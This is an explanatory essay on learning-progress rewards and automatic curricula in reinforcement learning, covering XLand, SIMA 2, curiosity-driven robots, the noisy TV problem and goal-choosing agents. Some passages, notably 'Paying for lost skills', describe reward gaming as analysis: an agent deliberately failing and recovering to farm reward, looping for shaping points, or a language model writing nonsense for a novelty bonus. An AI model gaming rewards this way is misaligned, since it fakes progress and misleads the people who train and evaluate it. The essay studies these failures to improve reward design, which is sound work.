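A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Some goals offer up to three ways to score. Players can't see one another's goals.

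An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes. The agent earns 1 for every step at which its goal holds and 0 otherwise. If it needs 300 steps to reach the right arrangement and then keeps it, its undiscounted return is 600. The policy receives a small image of the scene, readings about its movement and anything it is holding, and a description of the goal, but never the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, but within an episode the agent has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

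A program generates both the worlds and the games, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final round of training took 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

### The task filter

Most of these tasks would be too easy or too hard for any given agent. Before the program adds a proposed task to an agent's training set, it therefore runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a *control policy* that acts at random. It accepts the task only if three conditions hold:

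- The agent rarely scores high: $\Pr[R_{agent} > m_s] < m_{solved}$.
- The agent beats the control policy often enough: $\Pr[R_{agent} > R_{control} + m_>] > m_{>cont}$.
- The control policy does badly: its average return is below $m_{cont}$.

Here $R$ is the return from one episode, and each $m$ is an adjustable threshold. In Stooke and colleagues' example, $m_s$ is 450 and $m_{solved}$ is 0.1, so the program would reject any task on which the agent scored above 450 even once in ten episodes. With $m_>$ at 2 and $m_{>cont}$ at 0.9, the agent would have to beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten episodes. The settings listed for the actual runs were looser. A task counted as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten episodes, and the agent had to clearly beat the random policy only once.

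With suitable thresholds, this filter would keep only task B of the four earlier tasks, just as learning progress does. It would reject the mastered task A because the agent scores too high, task D because the agent never beats the random policy, and the coin flip because random guesses also win half the time. Comparing the agent with a random policy takes little compute and screens out tasks where success doesn't depend on skill.

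But suppose that on another task the agent scores 200, as it did a billion steps ago, and the random policy scores 0. This task can pass all three tests although the agent has stopped improving. The Minecraft agent's jungle planks would be a similar case, because luck in the starting place limits success. The filter measures whether the agent has some skill at a task and apparent room to improve, but the agent may be unable to improve further.

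Stooke and colleagues suggest an "interesting alternative" of using the agent's own past policy as the control. The second condition would then compare the agent with its earlier self, which would measure learning progress. The stalled task would fail, because 200 does not beat 200. But the condition as written would accept only tasks on which the agent had improved, so it would miss those the agent was forgetting. Stooke and colleagues used the random policy throughout. They also distinguish their method from teachers that use learning progress, among which they list those of Graves, Matiisen, Portelas and Kanitscheider, and they describe their filter as a hand-crafted heuristic.

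The program also selected the worlds by an agent's current success rate, rather than by how that rate was changing. In a separate run, an agent practised finding one object while the program made random changes to its worlds. The program kept a changed world if the agent scored in at least one of 100 trial episodes but in fewer than half of them.

### Copying the better agents

Thresholds that help an agent early in training may hold it back once it is stronger. XLand therefore adjusts them by *population-based training*, in which several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds and set of tasks. After an initial period, the program compares the agents every 100 million steps. If one is at least as good as another on every measure, and better overall by more than 1%, the program can overwrite the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one's weights, thresholds and training tasks.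 It then changes some of the thresholds slightly, for example by multiplying or dividing the required margin over the random policy by 1.2.

The comparison uses tasks that no agent trains on. Some games allow far higher scores than others, so Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's return on each game by an estimate of the best return that a mix of already trained agents can get. They compare these normalised scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. The 10th percentile is the score that the agent reaches or exceeds on 90% of games, so an agent cannot win by doing very well on a few games and badly on the rest.

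This outer loop compares how good the agents are, not how fast they are improving, but it still favours learning progress indirectly. If two copies of an agent start level and one has thresholds that make it learn faster, that one will probably be ahead at the next comparison, and the program will copy its thresholds. No agent receives a reward for learning faster.

### Generations and self reward-play

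Stooke and colleagues ran this process for five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began with new agents, which spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. This imitation, called *distillation*, adds a penalty when the new agent's action probabilities differ from the earlier agent's, except just after a step on which the new agent has earned reward. The exception lets the new agent use the earlier one as a guide to finding reward without having to copy what it does afterward. The best agent of each generation also became an opponent or partner for later ones.

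In the first two generations, the agents did not train on task reward. A beginner in XLand has little reason to experiment: once its goal holds, moving anything may lose the reward, and the agent cannot see that this has happened. Stooke and colleagues therefore introduced *self reward-play*, which rewards the agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on:

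$$r^{srp}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary task reward, 0 or 1, at step $t$. Suppose the goal is to be near a purple sphere. An agent that takes 100 steps to reach the sphere and stays there for the remaining 800 earns 800 in task reward, but only 1 in self reward-play. To earn more, it must walk away, return and walk away again. Whenever the agent earns this reward, the program sets the discount factor to zero, so earlier actions get no credit for later rewards. The agent therefore learns to bring about the next change as quickly as possible.

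The formula looks almost the same as the one for absolute learning progress in ALP-GMM, but self reward-play applies it to neighbouring steps of one episode, where a difference means only that something in the world has changed. ALP-GMM compares two whole episodes with training in between, so a difference can reflect learning. An agent with fixed weights could collect the self reward-play reward indefinitely by repeatedly stepping towards the sphere and away from it. Self reward-play is therefore an agent-level signal that encourages exploration but does not reward the agent for improving.

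### What each part contributed

Results on held-out test tasks show the effect of changing the reward. *Participation* is the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward.

| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 (self reward-play) | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 (task reward) | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Self reward-play produced agents that could get some reward on almost every task but had not learned to keep getting it. Three generations of training on task reward then raised the 10th percentile score from 23% to 82%, while participation hardly changed. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against a mix of other trained agents rather than a perfect player. The agents got no reward on the remaining 5% of tasks, which required things that people could not do either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold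 an object.

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. Agents trained from scratch with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either the task filter or self reward-play made participation much lower, and agents trained with both removed learned nothing useful. In a second set of runs, which lasted 20 billion steps, agents began by imitating an agent trained with self reward-play. In these runs, replacing population-based training with eight agents with fixed settings lowered the best agent's 10th percentile score by about 20%, and removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

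Choosing tasks was therefore very important in XLand. But Stooke and colleagues compared their filter with unfiltered tasks, not with a teacher that measured learning progress or with their own suggestion of using a past policy as the control. Their results are good evidence for adapting tasks to the agent, but little evidence about whether progress is the best guide.

The filter also produced an unplanned curriculum. From the third generation on, the agents trained more and more against strong opponents, in competitive games with fewer alternative ways to score. More of the tasks required the agent to change several things in the world before it earned any reward.

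### Experimentation and tool use

Some of the final agent's behaviour looks like an effort to gain information or abilities. In one test, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but there was no ramp. It had never encountered this situation, because the generated training worlds always included a way up. The agent moved around and threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, then walked up it to the pyramid. Its estimate of future reward rose sharply once it could see the pyramid beyond the slab.

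In another test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which means putting them roughly in a line with purple in the middle. It first pushed all three together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it found an arrangement that worked. It then looked again and stopped. Since it could not see its reward, it must have recognised the solution, or something associated with it, from the image.

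Stooke and colleagues write that the agent may have thrown objects to look for a hidden ramp, or may simply have learned to disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind likewise says that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently. The agent's failures support the more modest reading. It could not solve tasks that required several ramps. When it needed to build a ramp across a chasm, it fell in and got stuck, having never met an inescapable pit in training. In another task, it had to lead the other player to a particular floor, and needed to test that player's reactions to discover that the player would follow it. It never did so, but it learned to after 30 minutes of further training on an easier version of the task.

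The agent's history makes the episodes harder to interpret. Its predecessors in the first two generations were trained with self reward-play, which rewarded them for changing the world, and each later generation began by imitating the one before. The agent may have inherited its habit of throwing things about from that training. The case studies follow only agents with this history, so they cannot show whether task reward alone would have produced the same behaviour. DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent, trained in an expanded version called XLand 2.0, provides more direct evidence on that question. In both episodes, the experimenting also led to reward within the same two minutes, so neither tests whether the agent would make or keep a tool that it did not yet need.

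### Later agents in generated worlds

XLand's agents learned from scratch in worlds made of a few kinds of blocks, whereas more recent systems start from large pretrained models. The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays commercial video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent learns first from recordings of people, then by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for completing tasks and answering questions correctly. It can then practise in an unfamiliar game without further human examples. One Gemini model sets tasks, another scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), adds that this experience can train the next version of the agent. This process resembles XLand's generations.

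In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually at all of them, although the model that judged its success had also provided its training scores. The SIMA Team also tried the method in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. Practice in generated city scenes improved the agent's scores on most test tasks in generated natural landscapes.

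In this system, learning progress is only an optional signal for the teacher. The SIMA Team write that the task-setting model can look for tasks "likely to provide learning progress", but they don't report measuring it. In ASKA, the task-setter concentrated on the agent's weaker skills, but an agent can be weak at a skill whether it is improving or stuck. The agent's own reward depends on how well it carries out each task, so an attempt that scores 60 earns the same reward whether the previous one scored 20 or 60.

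## Learning progress paid to the agent as reward

With a reward for learning progress, the agent would receive 40 for raising its score from 20 to 60, and nothing for scoring 60 again.

Such a reward is most useful where the task itself gives the learner almost nothing to learn from. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. The baby can't yet stand and sees a chair only as an obstacle. A reward for getting closer to the box would only teach the baby to crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm. The baby does better to forget the sweets for a few months and play, because it can make progress now on crawling, standing and pushing things around, and getting the sweets will require all of these skills.

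### Regions of experience

Oudeyer and colleagues called the system in their robots *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*. The robot predicts what its sensors will show after each action, and it stores every experience as a set of sensor readings, an action and a result. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds 250 experiences, the program splits it in two. It tries cuts along each sensor and motor value and keeps the cut that makes the results within each half most alike. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors.

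To measure progress in a region, the program averages about 25 of its latest errors and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier:

$$LP = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{now}}$$

If the average error has fallen from 0.26 to 0.20, the progress is 0.06. The list includes only predictions made in that region, so the measurement doesn't change if the robot leaves for an hour and comes back.

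Oudeyer and colleagues then describe the robot's aim as maximising the discounted sum of future progress, and note that any reinforcement learning algorithm could be used for this. In their experiments they used a simpler method instead, because delayed rewards would have made the results harder to interpret. At each step the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress lately, except that it typically acts at random 35% of the time.

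### What the robots did

The first test used a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacts to sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. The robot could learn to predict the distance in this third case, but it was harder than in the second.

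For 250 steps the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and once it could predict those, it moved on to the ones that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the sounds with random effects. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder of the two learnable parts about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

In the *Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. The robot started with no information about either, and random actions almost never had any effect.

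In one typical run, the robot at first only moved its head for a while. It then bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and bashed in all directions. Next it looked closely around one of the objects, then began to bite the toy that could be bitten. Finally, it bashed the toy that could be bashed while looking at it.

Each run on the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. Although nobody had programmed biting or bashing as a goal, the simulated robot learned to bite the right toy reliably in every run and to bash the right one in 78% of runs. The full sequence, in which looking came first and both skills went from undirected to directed, appeared in 34% of runs.

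### A preference in the selection rule

Although Oudeyer and colleagues describe progress as an internal reward, no training algorithm used it to strengthen the robot's actions. The robot learned its predictions and its regions, but its preference for progress was built from the start into the line of code that picks the action with the highest value. Reversing the sign in that line would immediately make the robot favour situations in which its predictions were getting worse, without any change to what it had learned.

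The robot also never had to give up progress now for more progress later. Under the rule, it looked only one step ahead, and everything on the play mat returned to rest before the next action, so no action could prepare for another.

Neural networks don't change this by themselves. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put a simulated agent in a room with objects that it could push and turn. One network, the *world model*, learned to work out from camera images which action the agent had just taken. A second network, the *self-model*, learned to predict how large the world model's error would be over the next $T$ steps if the agent took a given action. The program then drew each action with probability

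$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\sigma(a)\big)$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the total error that the self-model predicts after action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the choice favours high values. The quantity is different, since this agent looks for error itself and not for a fall in error. But it too combines a learned forecast with a fixed rule for using it.

The rule was enough to produce something like play. The agent first learned how its own movements changed the view, then turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. It had an object within reach in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. Its world model also became better at inferring the forces on objects, with an accuracy of 51% against 42%. The agent went on to gather two objects together, which made prediction harder still, when it forecast 40 steps ahead but not when it forecast 5.

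### The noisy TV problem

A well-known weakness of favouring error is that an agent can get stuck on something its world model cannot learn. If Haber and colleagues' agent presses an object straight into the floor, for example, the object stays put however hard the agent pushes. The images then contain no information about the force, so the world model's error remains high, and an agent that favours error could go on pressing forever.

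Researchers call this the white-noise problem or the *noisy TV problem*. A television that shows static would trap an agent rewarded for surprise, just as the coin flip would trap Schmidhuber's controller from 1990. Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish two versions in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. The television may already be on, or the agent may have the remote control and produce noise whenever it presses a button. The second can be worse because the agent always carries the remote.

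Learning progress avoids the trap because the unpredictable part of the error cancels out. Let $R(t)$ be the part of the model's average error that more experience can remove, and $N$ the part that it can't. A reward for surprise pays $R(t) + N$. A reward for progress pays

$$\big[R(t) + N\big] - \big[R(t+1) + N\big] = R(t) - R(t+1)$$

For static, $R$ is 0 and $N$ might be 1. In an unfamiliar room, $N$ might be 0 while $R$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The reward for surprise is 1 for the static and 0.5 for the room, while the reward for progress is 0 for the static and 0.1 for the room. Haber and colleagues suggest adding learning progress as one way to deal with the problem.

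### Training a network on progress

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy with learning progress as the reward. The agent sits in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room shows a different behaviour. In one version, one object stands still, another moves back and forth, a third moves at random, and the last quarter contains a more lifelike behaviour, such as one ball chasing another or a ball that hides when the agent looks at it. The agent can see only one of these behaviours at a time, and its world model has to learn to predict them all.

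The program keeps two copies of the world model. The new one learns from each batch of observations, and the old one slowly follows it:

$$\theta_{old} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{old} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{new}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9995$, the old model lags about 2,000 updates behind the new one. The reward, which Kim and colleagues call *γ-Progress*, is the old model's loss minus the new one's on what the agent has just seen:

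$$r = L(\theta_{old}) - L(\theta_{new})$$

A separate network, the controller, uses reinforcement learning to estimate the discounted future reward of each of nine possible turns, and usually makes the turn with the highest estimate. When turning towards the chase leads to progress, training raises the estimate for that turn, so the controller's weights come to encode a tendency to make it.

Kim and colleagues compared this reward with four others. One was also a progress reward, but it compared the model with its version from just one update earlier. The other three were a novelty reward for unfamiliar observations, a disagreement reward for differences between the predictions of several world models, and a surprise reward equal to the prediction error. They tested each reward with eight lifelike behaviours, both in the mixed room and in a room where the other three objects all moved at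 random. The accuracy columns show how many times more accurate the final world model was than that of an agent turning at random. The last two columns count the behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise or showed no clear preference.

| Reward | Accuracy, mixed room | Accuracy, noisy room | Fixated on noise | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
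| Progress since the last update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The surprise agent always fixated on noise, while the two progress agents never did. But when the progress agent's two models were only one update apart, their losses were usually too similar to give a useful reward, and the agent showed no preference for anything in particular. The size of γ-Progress's lead is less certain than the lead itself. The averages vary a lot between behaviours, Kim and colleagues plotted the best five of ten runs, and the agent received object positions directly instead of having to find them in images.

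The γ-Progress agent quickly turned to the lifelike behaviour, then looked at it less as its world model learned to predict it. The controller's inputs partly explain this shift. The controller receives the last few observations, which include the positions of objects and the direction of its gaze, but no information about how well the world model predicts each object. It therefore can't learn a general rule such as "look at whatever you are improving at". Instead it learns a specific one, such as "look at the chase", which further training has to replace as the reward for it fades. If training had stopped midway, the controller would presumably have kept looking at the chase after there was nothing left to learn from it.

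### Noise, delay and a disappearing reward

The cancellation of $N$ holds only on average. Suppose that a model's true error falls by 0.01 between two measurements, while individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The program would need to average about 1,800 errors in each measurement for the improvement to be as large as the typical difference due to chance. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. If the program waits for more data before each update, the measurement improves but the model learns more slowly. If it compares models that are further apart, the improvement is larger, but it has to store old models and may overestimate how much is left to learn. Their slowly moving copy is a compromise that requires storing only one extra set of weights.

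Hou and colleagues deal with the noise differently. They show that comparing an old and a new model on one observation can give a negative result even when the model has learned something. So they train a second network to predict the error the previous model would have made on average in the same situation. The reward is this prediction minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that if the noise is normally distributed, the ideal form of this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

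The simplest test had two transitions. A picture of the digit 0 always led to the same picture, and a picture of the digit 1 led to a random picture of some other digit. The progress reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 steps. A rival method, which tries to estimate the noise and subtract it, took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random transition.

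They then trained agents in several environments. The table shows how much of the state space agents explored in MountainCar, a simple driving task, with and without an action that replaces the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Surprise, in a space of features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

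Rewarding learning progress was the most robust to noise, but it was not the best method without noise. Even with noise, its lead over rewarding disagreement is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points between them. The pattern was similar in a three-room maze, where a method that rewards unfamiliar views did slightly better without noise and learning progress did better with it.

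Delay may be one reason for the weaker results without noise. The program calculates the reward for an observation before the world model's next update, when the model learns from it. In both Kim and colleagues' system and Hou and colleagues', the agent therefore receives a reward for progress the model has already made in similar situations, on the assumption that this progress will continue. Past progress gives little indication of what the model would learn in places the agent has never visited, so something else has to bring the agent there, such as the random actions of Oudeyer and colleagues' robot. A novelty reward, by contrast, is highest in new places.

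The reward also disappears as the agent learns. This leads the agent to move on to new things, but it means the controller is always learning from rewards that are about to change. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are very rare, Hou and colleagues saw the progress reward fade as the agent ran out of things to explore. It then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached a new area. The agent began to score at about that time, while agents given other rewards needed at least 40 million steps to reach similar scores.

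### What a progress reward asks for

Suppose that a program could measure competence perfectly, and paid the agent $C(t+1) - C(t)$ at every step of its training. Without discounting, the payments over $T$ steps add up to the overall gain, as they did for Matiisen and colleagues' teacher:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[C(t+1) - C(t)\big] = C(T) - C(0)$$

An agent that improves steadily earns the same total progress reward as one that makes the same improvement at the last moment. The total is also small. If competence is a success rate, an agent that goes from never succeeding to always succeeding earns 1, the same as the task reward for a single success. This is why progress needed such a large weight in the example with three doors.

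Discounting changes what the agent should do. With a discount factor $g$, the sum over an unlimited training run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t\big[C(t+1) - C(t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t C(t+1) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t C(t)$$

The second sum on the right starts with $C(0)$, and the rest of it is $g$ times the first sum. Subtracting gives

$$-C(0) + (1-g)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t C(t+1)$$

The agent can't change $C(0)$, its competence at the start. The rest is a discounted sum of its competence at every later step, so rewarding progress in effect rewards becoming competent early and staying competent. With $g = 0.99$, an agent that immediately goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there earns 0.60. If it makes the same improvement 100 steps later, it earns 0.22. If it improves immediately but loses the skill after 100 steps, it earns 0.38.

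Kim and colleagues make the same point about world models, where competence means low loss. They write that rewarding the reduction in loss is "essentially equivalent" to rewarding low loss.

A progress reward may therefore encourage nothing that an ordinary reward doesn't. Suppose an agent attempts the same task at every step and receives a reward of 1 for each success. Its expected reward at each step is its current competence, so its expected return is the same discounted sum, without the factor $1-g$. Both rewards would rank any two courses of training in the same order. They differ in timing, because the agent receives the progress reward when it improves and the success reward gradually afterwards. They also differ when the agent can choose between tasks, since a reward for success depends only on the skills it uses, while a reward for measured competence can also depend on skills it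 isn't using.

### The link with reward shaping

Programmers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a goal, and these can backfire. An agent that earns a point for each step towards a target may learn to walk back and forth. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to avoid this in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

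$$F = g\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an infinite run these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the agent's starting state, so they can't change which policy is best, though they can make learning faster.

If competence is the potential, learning progress consists of exactly such a term and a remainder:

$$C(t+1) - C(t) = \big[g\,C(t+1) - C(t)\big] + (1-g)\,C(t+1)$$

The part in brackets only moves reward earlier. All of the lasting incentive comes from the remainder, a small reward at every step for being competent, equal to 1% of current competence when $g = 0.99$. Without discounting, the remainder is zero, but the agent still has an incentive if training ends, because the total reward then includes the final competence $C(T)$. The 1999 guarantee would hold only if the potential had the same value at the end of every run.

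This result requires the state to include the weights of the agent's network, because the agent's competence depends on them. Kim and colleagues' mathematical description includes the weights in the state, but their actual controller doesn't receive them as input.

The horizon is a more serious limitation. The sums above run over the whole of training, while a normal algorithm adds up rewards over a single episode or discounts them heavily within a few hundred steps. With $g = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, and learning a skill can take millions of steps. In practice, training therefore strengthens actions that are soon followed by measured progress. If practice on B would eventually make D learnable, the ideal sum includes the later gains on D, but the algorithm would give that practice almost no credit for them.

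### Paying for lost skills

Absolute progress removes the minus signs on which all this depends. Suppose that an agent's success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then recovers:

| Reward | For the fall | For the recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Absolute progress | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent could earn at most another 0.5 by really improving from 0.5, and only once. Ten rounds of falling and recovering would earn it 6. If the program measures competence from the agent's own attempts, failing on purpose has the same effect as forgetting.

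Signed progress closes this loophole only if the program records losses as well as gains. Suppose it tests the agent on a task just before and just after each session practising that task, and practising either A or B makes the agent worse at the other. A session on B earns a reward for the gain on B, with no deduction for the loss on A. The next session, on A, earns a reward for relearning what was lost, while the loss on B goes unrecorded. The agent can alternate forever and collect a positive reward each time. Testing the agent on both tasks every time would prevent this, as would comparing the score after each session with the score after the previous session on the same task. Oudeyer and colleagues reduced the risk differently, by giving each region its own predictor, so that learning in one region didn't overwrite what the robot had learned in another.

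### Progress rewards in current training

Rewards for learning progress remain uncommon, even in research on exploration. Of the seven rewards in Hou and colleagues' main comparison, only their own is based on learning progress. The other six use some form of prediction error, disagreement or novelty.

Rewards for learning progress seem to be rarer still in language-model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers use reinforcement learning to train these models, lists six methods with intrinsic rewards. Four adapt measures of surprise or novelty, such as how improbable the model's words are or how rarely it has produced a similar line of reasoning. The other two use the model's confidence. One of these, INTUITOR, has no other reward, so the model learns entirely from how certain it is of its own answers. None of the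 six methods rewards learning progress. A survey can miss methods, and companies don't publish everything they do, but this is some evidence that such rewards are uncommon.

The same survey lists rewards for "step-wise progress", which are easy to mistake for rewards for learning progress. A line of reasoning earns this reward if it brings the model closer to the right answer, whether or not the model has become better at solving such problems.

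The noisy TV problem also arises with language models. Yang and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for unusual words can raise its score by writing incoherent text. A progress reward should resist this, because predictions of nonsense soon stop improving.

But the usual training method makes such a reward hard to apply. A language model's weights don't change while it writes an answer, so its competence doesn't change either. If a program measured the model's improvement on a problem between one update and the next and added it to the reward, every answer to that problem would earn the same bonus, which would disappear when the algorithm subtracted the answers' average score. To reward one answer more than another, the program would have to measure how much training on each answer would improve the model, which would take a trial update and a new test for every answer. A bonus for progress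 on a problem could affect the model's behaviour much more easily if the model chose which problem to work on.

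## Agents that choose their own tasks

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learning signals. Each goal consists of a description that the agent receives as input, such as the coordinates of a target, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. For example, an autotelic robot might choose to push a cube to a certain spot, try it, and compute its own reward from where the cube ends up.

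Many autotelic agents pick their goals by learning progress. Most of these agents have a *chooser*, which picks the goal, and an *actor*, the policy that tries to reach it. Progress can guide the chooser without entering the actor's reward, so it may not be an agent-level signal even though the agent itself measures and uses it.

### CURIOUS

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The arm has four kinds of goal, called modules: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a point on the table, lifting a cube to a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. One actor network controls the arm for all four. It receives the state of the scene, the current module and the target, and outputs a movement.

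The chooser is a bandit, much like the ones that teachers use. In one episode in ten, the agent tests itself on a random module, without the random movements it otherwise makes to explore. Its progress on module $i$, written $LP_i$, is its success rate over its latest tests of that module minus its success rate over the same number of earlier ones. Of $N$ modules, the chooser picks module $i$ with probability

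$$P(i) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_k |LP_k|}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the arm is making progress on only one of the four modules, the chooser picks that module 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. It draws the exact target at random.

Learning progress is not part of the actor's reward, which is 0 when the goal holds and −1 when it doesn't. A stacking attempt earns the same reward whether or not the arm is getting better at stacking.

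Progress also affects what the actor learns from its memory. An episode in which the arm tried to lift a cube may also contain experience of pushing one, so the program can recompute the rewards as if pushing had been the goal. If pushing currently has a probability of 0.6, about 60% of each training batch is used to train pushing. This changes how much the actor trains on each goal, but the reward for a given goal still depends only on reaching it.

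The arm learned to reach first, then push, then lift and stack. In one run, its success at lifting fell after about 80,000 episodes for no obvious reason. The agent measured progress as the absolute change in success, so the fall led it to practice lifting again. To test this kind of recovery more systematically, Colas and colleagues shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. Agents that chose modules by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random.

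Choosing by progress also helped more as the researchers added impossible modules, in which the arm had to push cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. With seven of these and four learnable modules, an agent that chooses modules at random spends 64% of its episodes on the impossible ones.

### Control What You Can

In CURIOUS, learning progress only sets the probability of drawing each task. *Control What You Can* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, 2019) explicitly calls progress a reward, but the reward goes to the part of the agent that chooses tasks. The simulated agent moves around a walled arena with four objects: a tool, a heavy object that it can move only with the tool, an object that cannot be moved in half of all episodes, and an object that moves at random regardless of what the agent does. Each of the agent's five tasks is to bring itself or one of the objects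 to a given place.

After each attempt at task $i$, the program gives the bandit a reward of

$$r_i = |\rho_i| + \beta \times \text{surprise}_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the change in the agent's success rate on the task. The surprise term is 1 if the agent's prediction error for that object jumped well outside its usual range during the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Because $\beta$ is far below 1, surprise matters mainly while there is no progress to measure. The bandit keeps a running average $Q_i$ of these rewards and picks each task with probability proportional to $Q_i$.

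Each task has its own controller network, whose reward at every step is the negative squared distance to the goal. A planner between the bandit and the controllers learns which tasks help with which others, mostly from how quickly the agent completes one task right after another. For example, it learns to send the agent for the tool before the heavy object. The agent fetches the tool to help it complete the task it has already chosen, although this looks like acquiring a capability for later use.

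The highest possible average success rate was 70%, since the agent could fully master three tasks, succeed half the time at a fourth and never control the wandering object. After 10 million steps, the agent could control everything controllable. It practised moving itself first, then moving the tool and the unreliable object, and turned to the heavy object after about 3.5 million steps. Four comparison methods, including two that rewarded surprise or prediction error, learned only to move the agent itself.

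Blaes and colleagues also removed parts of the system. When the agent drew tasks uniformly at random instead of by learning progress, it still learned but took longer to master the hard tasks. Without surprise, it learned only to move itself, because surprise also trained the networks that propose intermediate goals. When the agent bumped into the tool by accident, the tool's sudden movement marked its location as a place worth going to, which made the first successes possible.

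Once the agent had learned what it could, it focused mostly on the unreliable object, because chance changes in the success rate counted as absolute progress. The coin flip causes the same problem for ALP-GMM.

In a second test, a robot arm had to use a hook to move a box it could not reach directly. The method with the progress-driven bandit and one comparison method both learned to do this almost perfectly, but the method with the bandit learned faster.

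### MAGELLAN

A bandit with one number per task works for five tasks, but not for the very large number of goals that people can express in language. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) trained a small language model with 248 million weights to pursue 25,000 goals in a text game called Little-Zoo. The agent can grasp objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores, and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with the objects present, and 80% of the goals are impossible, for example because there is no water. Only 0.1% require growing a carnivore, which takes at least ten correct actions.

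A run of 500,000 episodes allows an average of only 20 attempts per goal, too few to measure progress on each one separately. MAGELLAN instead trains a predictor, $C_\theta(g)$, to estimate the agent's chance of success at any goal $g$. The predictor uses the same language model as the actor and learns from the outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes. The program also keeps older copies of the predictor's weights, and estimates absolute progress by comparing the oldest copy with the current one:

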